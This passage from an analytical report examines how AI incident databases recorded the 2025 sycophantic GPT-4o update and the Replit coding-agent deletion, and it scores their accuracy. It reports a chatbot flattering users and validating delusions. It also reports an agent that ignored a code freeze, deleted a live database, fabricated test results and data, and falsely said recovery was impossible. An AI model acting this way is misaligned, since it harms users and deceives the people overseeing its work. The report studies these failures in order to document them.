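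Yet AIID has admitted events with no identified victim, including one about the same model. Incident 729 concerns GPT-4o's tokens, the chunks into which a language model divides text. Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, found that most of the longest Chinese tokens came from spam and pornography websites. The entry cites a single article and describes mostly possible consequences, such as hallucinations and poor performance. It lists OpenAI, OpenAI's users, researchers and ChatGPT among the harmed parties. If AIID could record a flaw in GPT-4o's training data on that basis, it could also have recorded the flawed reward signals that changed how the model treated its users. But AIID accepted the token case in its earlier years and might classify it only as an "issue" today.

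Two entries from 2025 are closer in time to the GPT-4o rollback. In Incident 1072, xAI's chatbot Grok reportedly inserted remarks about South Africa and "white genocide" into answers to unrelated questions. AIID dates this to 14 May, about two weeks after the rollback. In Incident 1173, Google's Gemini reportedly gave repetitive, self-deprecating answers because of a bug. Neither title names anyone who was harmed. In both cases a chatbot began answering strangely, as GPT-4o did after its update. Willison (2025) called that update "an AI personality bug".

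A concrete harm can be recorded even when it is very small. Incident 1028 is an unauthorised purchase of $31.43 by Operator, an OpenAI agent that could use websites on a person's behalf. A bank statement can show that the money was spent, but no comparable document exists for a user who felt a little too sure of a bad idea after talking to GPT-4o in late April 2025.

AIM has a lower threshold because it also collects hazards. About a week before the GPT-4o update, news outlets reported that OpenAI's new reasoning models made up information more often than their predecessors, at rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini. The OECD's *OpenAI’s New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* classes this as a hazard because false answers could plausibly lead to harm in sensitive situations, although the coverage reported no actual harm. The same reasoning would fit the GPT-4o update well,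 since a chatbot that praises someone for giving up their medication could also plausibly lead to harm.

AIM later applied an even looser standard to flattery. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Give Harmful Advice Due to Excessive Flattery, Study Finds* (2026) is based on a Stanford-led study in *Science*, which found that 11 leading chatbots often validated and flattered users. The summary identifies no injured person, but AIM reasoned that the chatbots had directly led to harm. The lack of an identified victim therefore can't explain why AIM would have no page on the update. It is a better explanation for AIID, although Incidents 729, 1072 and 1173 show that its editors have not applied the requirement strictly.

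### Whether the harm was too thinly spread

Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT each week, and the update may have slightly harmed some of them and not harmed most. Such an effect is hard to describe in an entry built around an event and its victims. But AIID's Incident 1253, dated 27 October 2025 and titled "Large-Scale Mental Health Crises Allegedly Associated with ChatGPT Interactions", is about harm across a whole population of users.

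That entry draws on OpenAI's own figures. Atherton reports that the company estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. It also said that recent model updates had cut undesirable answers by 65–80% in several areas of mental health. The 0.05% figure measures how often people express distress to ChatGPT, not how often ChatGPT causes or worsens it, so the evidence of a causal role is not obviously better than for the April update.

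The important difference may be that OpenAI published exact hallucination rates for o3 and o4-mini, which journalists could quote. There was no similar figure for the GPT-4o update because OpenAI had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy. The lack of such a test helped the update get released, and it also left journalists and editors without a simple measure of what had gone wrong.

Atherton is wary of relying on such numbers. Atherton argues that a company that treats harmful replies in a crisis as measurable deviations risks presenting them as rare errors, when the danger may come from building systems that simulate care and keep people engaged. That is a fair warning about how to interpret a rate, but a rate at least gives an editor something definite to record when most of the people affected will never come forward.

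### Whether the quick fix kept it out

AIID's other entries provide little support for the idea that the GPT-4o episode was over before anyone thought of recording it. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release, but AIID has entries for other events that were dealt with quickly. Grok posted antisemitic statements praising Hitler in July 2025, and the case became Incident 1146. Atherton notes that it received both sustained media coverage and a rapid response from the platform. AIID also has an entry for the Replit deletion, although the customer recovered the lost database within days.

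A quick fix could matter more at AIM, where the classification depends on how journalists frame a story. Many articles on the rollback were about OpenAI correcting a problem. If AIM labelled most of them "complementary information", the rollback would have counted as neither an incident nor a hazard.

The page on o3 and o4-mini shows how much these labels can vary. Going by the reasons AIM gives, 13 of 28 articles on the page are hazards, 11 are incidents and four are complementary information. Most of the 28 cover the same hallucination figures. For some articles, AIM's model classified the false answers as harm that had already occurred, and for others as a possible source of harm. Four articles are instead about ChatGPT's ability to work out where a photograph was taken. Because the labels vary this much, slightly different coverage of the rollback could have changed whether it got a page.

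The OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* describes OpenAI's later decision to retire GPT-4o altogether. As in the rollback, the company withdrew a model that was too affirming. AIM's stated reason is that the retirement was not "merely a complementary update" because of the alleged harms behind it. By then, OpenAI faced eight lawsuits alleging that GPT-4o had contributed to suicides and mental health crises. There were no such lawsuits about the update in April 2025. If AIM really has no page on the rollback, the absence of such lawsuits is probably the best explanation.

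### Whether the editors ran out of time

Atherton says AIID added many deepfake cases late because of limited resources and "the evolving process by which incidents become legible as discrete, documentable events". The second explanation fits the GPT-4o update better.

Lack of time can easily delay an entry by months, but it is a less convincing explanation for a gap that has lasted more than a year and a half. In the same two months as the update, AIID added separate entries for fake images of the singer Katy Perry at the Met Gala in 2024 and in 2025, and another for a student's complaint about a professor's undisclosed use of AI. An entry on the rollback would have taken little research, since OpenAI had already published the dates, a description of the behaviour and a likely cause. The editors have not overlooked OpenAI in general, as it is the developer with the most reported incidents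 in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses AIID's reports.

The idea of a "legible" event explains more. If someone asks Grok an ordinary question and gets a reply about "white genocide", a single screenshot shows the fault. A flattering answer is harder to recognise as a fault, because ChatGPT had always been encouraging to some extent and the update made it more so across a great many conversations. A reader can see the problem in an extreme example, such as the reply about medication, but most of the change was a matter of degree. Atherton makes a related argument about the press, that what the public regards as an incident depends less on the harm than on whether the circumstances make a clear story.

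This is an inference from the existing entries, because AIID doesn't publish its reasons for leaving events out. AIID relies on submissions, a large share of which come from Atherton, so the update may be missing simply because nobody submitted it.

### How sycophancy entered through people who were harmed

AIID recorded the same sycophantic tendency when it was part of an account of someone's injury or death. The table compares AIID's dates for six such entries with the dates of the update, which OpenAI released on 24–25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The harms described in the entries are allegations from lawsuits, relatives and press reports.

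| Entry | AIID's date | Allegation | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1569 | 28 March 2025 | GPT-4o reinforced a man's delusions before a suicide attempt | Four weeks before the update |
| 1192 | 11 April 2025 | ChatGPT gave a 16-year-old harmful guidance before his death by suicide | Two weeks before the update |
| 1151 | 26 May 2025 | ChatGPT validated an autistic user's theory about faster-than-light travel before the user went to hospital | Four weeks after the withdrawal |
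| 1106 | 13 June 2025 | Chatbots reinforced delusions in several people | Draws on reports from March to June |
| 1204 | 5 August 2025 | ChatGPT reinforced delusions before a murder-suicide in Connecticut | Three months after the withdrawal |
| 1253 | 27 October 2025 | ChatGPT had a part in mental health crises on a large scale | Six months after the withdrawal |

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1106* covers the widest range of cases. Eugene Torres reportedly followed ChatGPT's advice to misuse ketamine and isolate himself. Police reportedly killed Alexander Taylor in April 2025 after he had asked ChatGPT to reconnect him with an AI entity. Other people reportedly entered psychiatric care against their will or were told by a chatbot to stop taking their medication. The entry is based on three articles from Futurism and one from the New York Times. The systems it lists include GPT-4o,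 GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and "therapy chatbots", so it doesn't tie every case to one model.

The entry's description doesn't use the term "sycophancy". The term appears in AIID's roundup for June and July 2025, where Atherton names it as a common factor in Incidents 1106 and 1151. Atherton describes a chatbot that mirrors the user's worldview or emotions to sustain engagement. The entry includes neither this explanation nor OpenAI's, which traced the April update's behavior to changes in training.

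Lawsuits provide more detail about individual conversations. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1569* (2026) concerns Michael Lines, a Californian who had told GPT-4o about his bipolar disorder and medication. According to his complaint, he discussed religious delusions with the chatbot for weeks, and it validated his belief that he was Jesus, took on a divine persona and failed to redirect him when he expressed suicidal intent. Lines overdosed and survived. He filed the complaint on 1 July 2026, and AIID created the entry three days later. An editor's note explains both dates and links to the complaint, which makes the allegations unusually easy to trace.

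Incident 1192 concerns Adam Raine, whose parents have sued OpenAI over his death. Transcripts reportedly show that the chatbot offered empathetic support but also validated his suicide attempts and at times discouraged him from telling his family. The parents allege that OpenAI's design choices encouraged dependency. That allegation is closer to an explanation of the cause than anything in Incident 1106, although the description doesn't specify which design choices.

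Entries of this kind aren't limited to mental health. In Incident 1818, ChatGPT allegedly advised a tenant in Denmark to withhold rent and reinforced the tenant's false business claims, and the tenant was later evicted. Excessive agreement can evidently lead to eviction too, but here again the behaviour entered AIID only after a serious loss.

AIM's pages took a similar approach. The OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Religious Psychosis Sparks Mental Health Concerns* (2025) appeared on 20 May 2025, three weeks after the rollback. It calls the event an incident on the grounds that testimonies and expert opinions confirmed harm that was "not speculative". A later page, the OECD's *ChatGPT-Induced Psychosis and Mental Health Crisis* (2026), covers users with psychosis-like states and depression, some of whom went to hospital or separated from their families.

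AIM's fullest account of flattery is about Allan Brooks, a Toronto man with no history of mental illness. According to the OECD's *ChatGPT Reinforces Delusions, Leading to Mental Health Crisis in Canadian Man*, Brooks talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours over 21 days, and it repeatedly affirmed his belief in a nonexistent mathematical breakthrough. In its reasons for several of the individual articles, AIM calls the flattering replies a malfunction. For another article, it concludes that ChatGPT "did not malfunction per se" and that its design and training had made it sycophantic. That conclusion is the closest the page comes to OpenAI's explanation of April 2025, but it mentions neither the update nor its withdrawal.

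These entries record the most serious part of the behaviour, a chatbot's validation of false or dangerous beliefs, along with the reported injuries. They omit the April update, the change to the rewards, the tests that failed to catch the behaviour and the rollback. A developer could learn from Incident 1106 that chatbots may reinforce delusions, but not how training can strengthen this tendency or why tests may miss it.

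Anyone writing about later cases could have found information about the rollback. In August 2025, Euronews (2025) reported on changes to how ChatGPT handles personal dilemmas and reminded readers that OpenAI had withdrawn an overly agreeable version in April. A similar sentence would have been enough to connect a person's experience with a known problem in the product, as long as the editor didn't present the update as the cause.

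AIM has recorded effects of training even where there was no individual victim. The OECD's *Study Finds Warmer AI Chatbots Make More Mistakes and Spread Misinformation* (2026) describes University of Oxford research in which chatbots trained to sound warmer were up to 30% less accurate and 40% more likely to validate users' false beliefs. *AI Chatbots' Sycophancy Fuels Harmful Delusions and Mental Health Risks* (2026), also from the OECD, treats excessive agreement as a systemic problem, based on studies from MIT and Stanford. AIM therefore covers sycophancy both as a general finding about chatbots and as part of one man's crisis, but the searches did not find the GPT-4o rollback there.

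### What the dates rule out

The April update can't explain all the chatbot delusions reported in the following months. It came too late to have caused Incidents 1569 and 1192. Lines took the overdose on 28 March 2025 and Raine died on 11 April, but OpenAI didn't start releasing the update until 24 April. Even if every allegation in the two lawsuits is true, the replies must have come from an earlier version of GPT-4o.

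Incident 1491 concerns a homicide and an assault in Readfield, Maine, on 19 February 2025, in a case where someone reportedly linked ChatGPT use to a delusional state. ChatGPT may have played a part, but the April update could not have, because it had not yet been released.

The earlier versions may have had a milder form of the same fault. OpenAI said the update made GPT-4o "noticeably more sycophantic", which suggests a difference of degree. In a post a few days earlier, quoted in VentureBeat's *Ex OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality too sycophantic. By that account, the trouble began before 24 April, and the rollback may have returned users to a version that already had some of it. But Altman didn't say which updates were responsible, so his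 post can't show what Lines or Raine experienced.

Dates after the rollback are harder to interpret than dates before the update, which rule it out as a cause. ChatGPT was no longer running the withdrawn version when the user in Incident 1151 went to hospital in late May, or at the time of the deaths in Connecticut in August. But AIID normally dates an incident by the day of the event, and a delusion may develop over weeks of conversation, so someone harmed in May could have begun talking to the chatbot in April. This leaves a small possibility that the update was involved, which only dated transcripts could confirm.

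The date on Incident 1106 is particularly misleading. AIID dates it 13 June, more than six weeks after the rollback, so a reader who sorts entries by date might conclude that everything in it happened later. But its description refers to reports going back to March. It also places Taylor's death in April without giving the day, which matters because OpenAI released and withdrew the update in the last week of that month. Similarly, the articles on AIM's page about Brooks appeared between 8 and 11 August 2025, but the page's summary doesn't give the dates of the 21 days of conversation.

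People reported harm both before and after the update, which is consistent with GPT-4o having been sycophantic for much longer than a few days and the update making it temporarily worse. The reports don't prove this, because journalists and lawyers found these cases by looking for people who had suffered, many of whom were already vulnerable. The cases can't show how much more often the model validated a delusion on 26 April than a month earlier.

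### One entry per harm or one per model change

AIID could reasonably defend recording people's injuries instead of changes to models, because an injury to a particular person can be investigated. There may be transcripts, medical records or a police report, and an editor can ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the chatbot. A court may later test the editor's answer. These checks aren't possible for the unknown number of people who received slightly worse advice during a few days in April.

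Recording each harm separately also discourages easy explanations. An editor who filed the 2025 cases under "GPT-4o update" would have blamed the update for two events that happened before its release. Atherton acknowledges that the evidence doesn't always establish causation in cases of self-harm, but argues that the entries still matter because they show how a chatbot can become part of a crisis.

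Another objection to entries about models is that OpenAI and other companies change their chatbots constantly, so the more serious entries would be hard to find if every change that annoyed users became an incident. Companies might also publish less about their mistakes if a candid explanation automatically added to their incident count.

But at present, a case is recorded only if someone suffers badly enough to attract a journalist or a lawyer. AIID learned of the allegations about Lines fifteen months after the overdose. People who lost money, quarrelled with a relative or stopped a treatment for a week are much less likely to appear. Entries also vary in how much they cover. Raine's death has its own entry with nine reports, while Incident 1106 combines a death, several psychiatric commitments and an arrest in one entry with four reports. The number of entries therefore doesn't measure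 how many people chatbots have harmed or how often a model behaved badly.

The GPT-4o update, by contrast, had a clear beginning and end. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats it as a single event that ended in a rollback four days later. The developer admitted the fault, so an editor could have stated it as fact. An entry could also have recorded the details most useful for preventing a repeat, including the testers' unease and the missing evaluation. In aviation safety, one of AIID's models, people learn from such failures even when there is no crash.

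One difficulty is that OpenAI's explanation kept changing. On 28 April, VentureBeat quoted OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin as saying the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI then published two posts, each giving a different cause. AIM doesn't revise its summaries, so a page created on 28 April could have preserved an explanation that OpenAI soon replaced. AIID's editors can revise entries, so their database is better suited to this kind of event.

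AIID already departs from one entry per harm when it seems useful. Incident 1118, which Atherton calls a "cluster-level record", combines several years of alleged identity fraud by North Korean IT workers. Atherton also says the editors are still working out whether to log another deepfake advertisement or wait until there are enough to name a cluster. They have no fixed rule that would prevent an entry about a model.

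The case for giving the April update a separate entry is stronger than the case against it. The objection about trivial changes is weak when a developer withdraws a model and acknowledges a safety concern. The editors could record the update as an "issue" without claiming that anyone was injured, and could leave the entries about people as they are. Recording the release and rollback dates separately would let readers see that Raine's death and Lines's overdose came before the update, and look more closely at any case from the last week of April.

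## How the trackers described the Replit deletion

Unlike the GPT-4o rollback, the Replit deletion definitely appears in both large trackers, as Incident 1152 in AIID and on a page dated 19 July 2025 in AIM. Three web searches on 6 December 2026 found no AIAAIC entry, though one may exist. AIID's description is about 60 words long and AIM's summary about 50, so one misleading phrase can be a good part of what a reader learns.

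### What AIID's description keeps

According to the AI Incident Database, an AI assistant on Replit's platform reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The assistant is also described as fabricating test results, creating fake data and falsely claiming that a rollback was impossible. The entry lists the consequences as "significant data loss" and distrust among users.

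This is a good summary of the agent's behaviour because it records the ignored instruction, false data and false advice as well as the deletion. The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025) quotes a machine-learning engineer, Kriti Goyal, who similarly separates the technical error from the failures to follow instructions and answer truthfully. Goyal notes that traditional software testing isn't designed to catch such problems.

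AIID also avoided the most dramatic language in its sources. The headlines of the attached articles include "goes rogue", "told fibs galore" and "lies to cover its tracks", but AIID's description uses only "incorrectly claimed". That wording is accurate whether the agent made up its answer or didn't know about the rollback feature, both of which Lemkin considered, according to Nolan.

The AI Incident Database's *インシデント 1152*, the machine-translated Japanese version of the entry, renders "incorrectly claimed" as a phrase meaning "wrongly judged". This changes the meaning, because Lemkin could read the agent's claim on a screen, but nobody observed the agent making a judgement.

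The entry describes the harm less well. Its title ends with "Loss of Production Data" and the last sentence of the description refers to significant data loss, but neither indicates that the loss was temporary. A careful reader could infer from the words "delaying recovery" that the data came back, but someone who reads only the title could not.

The title also refers to "Unauthorized Destructive Commands", a detail that comes from the agent. In messages reproduced in PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool*, the agent wrote that it had run "a destructive command without asking". AIID's "reportedly" correctly marks this as unconfirmed but doesn't indicate that the original source was the system under suspicion.

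AIID's list of harmed parties is too broad. Besides SaaStr and Lemkin, it includes the database's end users and "developers using Replit in production environments". None of the five attached articles identifies another developer who lost anything in this event. The agent did write that users could not access the platform, but in the same message it wrongly said the data was permanently lost.

### Where AIM's account differs

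According to the OECD's summary, the assistant "ignored explicit instructions not to alter code", deleted a live database and "fabricated data to cover up the error". The summary leaves out the freeze, the false test results and the false claim about restoring the data. The last omission is the most serious because, according to SaaStr, that claim nearly prevented the recovery.

AIM also describes the instructions too narrowly, as a ban on altering code. Tom's Hardware quotes the directive as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission", which covers data as well as code. A ban on altering code would not obviously rule out a database command, so AIM's wording makes it less clear that the agent disobeyed its instructions by deleting the records.

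The phrase "to cover up the error" adds a motive and implies that the fake data came after the deletion. The dates don't support that order for all of the data. *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) follows Lemkin's posts day by day and dates the first fake people to 13 July, several days before the deletion. The agent did make false statements after the deletion, but AIM's summary omits them.

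The clearest error is AIM's reference to "permanent data loss" in its reason for classing the event as an incident. The rollback had restored the data no later than 19 July, the date AIM gives its page. AIM's summary doesn't use the word "permanent", so the two AI-generated passages on the page differ about how serious the loss was.

Correcting this error probably wouldn't change the "incident" label, because AIM also classed Claude's deletion of a law professor's notes as an incident, although the professor got the files back. But the error would matter to anyone using AIM to study how often coding agents do irreversible damage, because they would wrongly count the Replit deletion as irreversible.

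In the same passage, AIM attributes the harm to the system's "malfunction and misuse". Misuse normally means using a system for a bad purpose or in a way the user should have known was wrong, and AIM doesn't identify anyone who did this. The Stack criticised Lemkin for believing the agent instead of reading the documentation, and SaaStr partly blamed itself for assuming that the databases were separate, but these mistakes are closer to carelessness than misuse. AIM blames the malfunction alone in its next sentence, so "misuse" may not refer to anything specific in the case.

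### How the wording changed after Lemkin's posts

The idea of a cover-up began with Lemkin. In the post that TechTarget dates to 17 July, Lemkin complained that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues" with fake data and fake reports. In a later post about the deletion, which Athrappully reports, Lemkin wrote that the agent "hid and lied about it".

Journalists then combined these complaints. Gil wrote that the agent deleted the database "and then tried to cover it up", while Cybernews put the deletion, the fictional users and the lies "to cover its tracks" in one headline. SFist (2025) used the phrase "Hallucinates a Cover-Up". AIM later described the agent as having fabricated data to hide the deletion itself.

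The motive reported in the press came from Lemkin, who had interpreted the false records as an attempt to hide bugs. He could directly observe only that records and test results were false. AIM applied his interpretation to a different event and presented it as fact, without attributing it to anyone.

In a second change, some reports called the deleted database a codebase. A database holds an application's records, such as Lemkin's list of executives, while a codebase is the program's source code. Lemkin wrote that Replit "deletes our entire database". NDTV reported the alleged deletion of "a code base during a test run", and The Cyber Express used almost the same phrase. Gil's headline uses "Codebase", but the article describes a deleted database. The term "code freeze" may have contributed to the confusion.

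Neither tracker repeated this mistake in its own text. But AIID displays The Cyber Express' headline, "Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It", below a description of a deleted database. A reader who doesn't know the difference could reasonably conclude that Lemkin lost both.

The description of the fictional people also changed as the story was retold. The Register described a database of 4,000 records full of them. The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) referred to "over 4,000 fake users", and CPO Magazine's *Replit AI Meltdown Trashes Vibe Coding Project Amid Data Wipe* had "Fake Accounts" in its headline. An invented name in a table is not necessarily a user, much less an account that someone could log in to. AIID avoids this error by using the term "fake data", though it omits the number of records.

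### How a temporary loss came to look permanent

The agent was the first to describe the loss as permanent. PC Gamer reports that the agent called its action irreversible because it had replaced the existing tables with empty ones. The agent also wrote that all personal data was permanently lost. Lemkin corrected this publicly after trying the rollback, but some journalists missed or omitted the correction.

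Some news outlets also misread the reply from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, which mentioned that Replit already had a one-click restore. PC Gamer reported that this feature was "now in place", as if Replit had added it in response to the deletion. Tom's Hardware wrote that backups and rollbacks were "going to be improved" and did not mention that the data had been restored. Readers of either article could easily think that Lemkin had no way to recover the data.

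CPO Magazine described the agent as "irrevocably deleting" all the user's work. The Economic Times reported the recovery, but under the subheading "Replit's rollback failed, then worked". In the posts it quotes, the rollback worked and had not failed earlier. The agent had only told Lemkin that it wouldn't work.

AIM's phrase "permanent data loss" may come from an article like these, or the model that wrote the passage may have added "permanent". If the word came from the press, the agent's incorrect report may have ended up in a public record as a finding about the agent.

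Landymore avoided the mistake in *AI-Powered Coding Assistant Deletes Company Database, Says Restoring It Is Impossible*. The headline attributes the claim that restoration was impossible to the AI, and the article reports that the rollback had restored the data. A person or language model summarising only the headline could still make the mistake.

### What the five attached articles add

The five reports in Incident 1152 relied largely on the same posts, so they are not five independent confirmations of the story.

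| Report | Main evidence | Data recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Lemkin's and Masad's posts on X | Not mentioned |
| The Register | Lemkin's blog, posts on X and LinkedIn video | Reported |
| The Economic Times | Lemkin's posts and video, and Masad's reply | Reported |
| Cybernews | Lemkin's posts and video, and Masad's reply | Not mentioned |
| The Cyber Express | The posts, a statement from Replit and outside comments | Not mentioned |

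The Register asked Replit for comment but had not received an answer when it published. The Cybernews and Economic Times articles have much in common, including a Reddit joke about a drunk uncle and figures on a rival company's funding. One outlet may have drawn on the other, or both may have used a third source.

Only The Cyber Express obtained new evidence about the event. A Replit spokesperson told it that separating the production database from the development database had previously "required manual configuration by the developer". The spokesperson said that Replit now separated them automatically and that the agent could no longer modify production data under any circumstances.

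That statement helps explain how the agent reached the live data, although Replit had an interest in how it presented the problem. SaaStr describes the shared database as how Replit apps worked, which puts more responsibility on Replit's design. The spokesperson says a developer could have set up separation, which puts more on Lemkin. Both accounts can be true if sharing was the default. AIID's description includes neither, even though its editors had attached the article containing Replit's account.

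The five articles contain statements from two parties, Lemkin and Replit, plus the agent's messages. None includes a command log or the full conversation. The number of reports reasonably indicates how much attention AIID's editors found, but not how well anyone had confirmed the details.

AIID did not attach some sources that would each have added more than another retelling of the same posts. SaaStr's account covers the shared database, the recovery and the fixes, and The Stack names the underlying models. The *Fast Company* article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* also reports the recovery.

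The choice of articles also affects the MIT tracker's automatic coding. The tracker scores the severity of each incident in ten categories of harm and rates its confidence in the analysis. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that the quality and detail of the reports vary. Three of the five reports omit the recovery, so a model could overestimate the damage even if it read them all correctly.

### How the entries score on the nine aspects

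The table scores both entries on the nine aspects of a full account, based on each tracker's own text and fields, not the attached articles. An aspect gets one point if the tracker records its main facts accurately, half a point if it records only some of them, and none if they are missing or wrong.

| Aspect | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1: deletion, false test results and fake data | ½: deletion and fake data, with an unsupported motive |
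| Instructions in force | 1: freeze and repeated instructions | ½: instructions about code only |
| Later statements | ½: the false rollback claim, but not the agent's first vague message | 0 |
| Model and version | 0 | 0 |
| Cause | 0 | 0: "malfunction and misuse", with no explanation |
| Number exposed | ½: names SaaStr and Lemkin, but gives no number of records and adds doubtful groups | ½: names Lemkin, but gives no number of records |
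| Detection and missed tests | ½: false test results, but not the failed batch job | 0 |
| Harm and recovery | ½: implies a recovery, but stresses the loss | 0: calls the loss permanent |
| Fix | 0: a "Responded" tag with no details | 0 |
| **Total** | **4 of 9** | **1½ of 9** |

Another reader might change a few of these scores by half a point, and the aspects are not equally important. But the gap between the trackers is large and comes mostly from how they describe the agent's conduct. Both give almost no technical detail.

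The posts and articles contain neither the exact prompts nor a complete command log, so neither tracker could have established what triggered the deletion. Replit's promised postmortem could have supplied some of this information, but AIID doesn't attach one.

AIID's editors could have added most of the missing information from the five articles they had already attached. The Register reported that the fake data came before the deletion, and both The Register and The Economic Times reported the recovery. Four of the five articles covered Replit's response, three of them in some detail. The Stack named the models, but none of the five attached articles did.

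Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reports that all new apps would start with a clean production database, and that developers would have to move changes into it manually. Replit's current documentation states that the agent reads production data through a read-only copy. The read-only copy addresses the access that let the agent delete live records, so it is probably the most useful detail for other companies building coding agents.

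The AI Incident Database (AIID) did not update its description to reflect any of this. In January 2026, the description on its *Replit* page had the same three sentences as the current entry. AIID has since changed the entry's list of implicated systems, replacing "Agentic AI system" with "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems". That change may have been part of a general cleanup of labels, so it doesn't prove that an editor reread the entry.

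Lack of space is not a convincing explanation. The AI Incident Database's description of Incident 1671, a file deletion on 10 July 2026, is also about 60 words long. It names the model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and its high-autonomy mode, gives the destructive command, explains that an agent had expanded a folder name incorrectly, and reports that OpenAI was adding safeguards.

AIM can record some of these details too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.6 and Cursor, the coding tool the company used to run it. The summary also mentions the deleted backups and a 30-hour outage. These later entries may be better partly because their sources had more technical detail, but they show that both formats have room for it.

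### How far the trackers' limits excuse the errors

One defense of AIID and AIM is that they index public reports and do not investigate accidents. They can't demand Replit's logs or make Lemkin publish his prompts, and they would record far fewer events if they waited for certainty. AIID hedges its claims with "reportedly" and attaches the articles so that readers can check the claims. AIM labels its text as AI-generated and warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its member countries.

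This answers some of the criticism well. It would be unreasonable to blame either tracker for omitting the prompts, the command log or a confirmed trigger. Leaving out the model is a lesser fault at AIID, because an editor working only from the five attached articles would not have learned which model was involved. A cautious description is also better than one that fills such gaps with guesses.

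But if AIID's job is to index what the press reported, its description should include the successful rollback, which two of the attached articles reported. The word "reportedly" doesn't make up for the omission, because it doesn't tell readers that the same source later reported that the data had been recovered.

The attached articles are also a weaker safeguard than they seem, because readers often see the description without them. AIID repeats the description on its pages about Replit and about coding assistants, and translates it into other languages. Readers who see it there learn of "significant data loss" but would have to open the full entry, and then the right article, to find out that Lemkin got the data back.

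AIM's page is harder to defend because it contains false and unsupported statements as well as omissions. An index can repeat a journalist's mistake, but it should attribute the claim. AIM instead uses the claim of permanent loss as a reason for its own classification. A general warning that a language model wrote the text doesn't help readers identify which part is wrong.

AIID could fix its largest omission without making the description longer. It could replace the last sentence, which reports data loss and distrust in 16 words, with these 13: "The rollback restored the data, and Replit began separating development and production databases." AIM's errors would be just as easy to correct, but its pipeline doesn't revise published summaries.

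## What the classification codes say about the behaviour

Researchers sorting through thousands of entries usually filter them by coded fields before reading descriptions. For the Replit deletion, those fields contain much less information about the agent's conduct than AIID's short description does. AIID's main code for the event is lack of capability, and most of AIM's codes concern who lost what.

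### The MIT taxonomy

Incident 1152 on Replit and Incident 1106 on chatbots and delusions both carry codes from the MIT taxonomy. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, built it from earlier lists of AI risks, and their March 2026 version covers 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Three of its codes describe how a risk arises:

- **Entity.** A human, an AI system, or "other", which includes interaction between the two.
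- **Intent.** Intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, unintentional if it was unexpected, and "other" if the source doesn't specify.
- **Timing.** Before deployment, after deployment, or "other".

The rest of the taxonomy sorts risks by the kind of hazard or harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harm; and AI system safety, failures and limitations. These divide into 24 subdomains, although AIID's pages still refer to 23. Two of the domains matter most for the 2025 episodes.

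| Subdomain | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Users who trust, depend on or humanise AI systems, and come to harm through it |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | People who hand over key decisions, or systems that reduce human control |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values | Systems that act against the goals of designers or users, possibly through deception |
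| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Abilities that could cause mass harm, such as weapons development |
| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Decisions that people cannot understand or explain |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | The treatment of AI systems that might be sentient |
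| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Conflict, collusion or cascading failures among several systems |

Slattery and colleagues wrote these categories for risks that people had predicted, many of which had never happened. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the poor fit between such categories and records of real events among the field's unsolved problems. The domains are also designed to overlap, so a risk can belong to several. But each AIID entry shows only one subdomain, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative had its models assign a single category when it tested them in June 2026.

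### What the codes record for each entry

| Field | Incident 1152 (Replit) | Incident 1106 (delusions) |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomain | 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use |
| Entity | AI | AI |
| Intent | Unintentional | Unintentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment | Post-deployment |

The two entries have the same three causal codes and are classified differently only by subdomain, even though one is about an agent that deleted records against instructions and the other is about chatbots that encouraged delusions.

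The intent code is particularly hard to interpret because a single code covers the deletion, the invented data and the false claim about restoring the database, and the definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. Lemkin clearly did not expect to lose the records, but nobody has established whether false test results were an expected result of the agent's attempt to deliver a finished app.

"Post-deployment" correctly describes when people in Incident 1106 were harmed, but the code cannot record a cause in training, and OpenAI traced the fault in its April update to training. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that companies release, monitor and retrain models in continuous cycles, so a simple before-and-after division omits a lot. The GPT-4o update fits both categories because it was a change in training to a product already in use.

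According to the AI Incident Database, the language model that assigns these codes first summarises the reports and identifies the harms, then selects the subdomain and causal codes. It also writes a short justification for each decision. AIID's Replit entry doesn't display any justification, so readers can't see why the model assigned 7.3.

AIM uses more codes, but they don't describe the agent's conduct any better. On its Replit page, the OECD lists five principles: accountability, privacy and data governance, robustness and digital security, safety, and transparency and explainability. The harm types are "Economic/Property" and "Reputational", and the affected stakeholder is "Business". The system's tasks are "Content generation" and "Interaction support/chatbots", which would equally describe a customer-service bot. No code on the page indicates that the system could run commands on a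 live database, or that anyone had told it not to.

### Searching for disobedience followed by a false report

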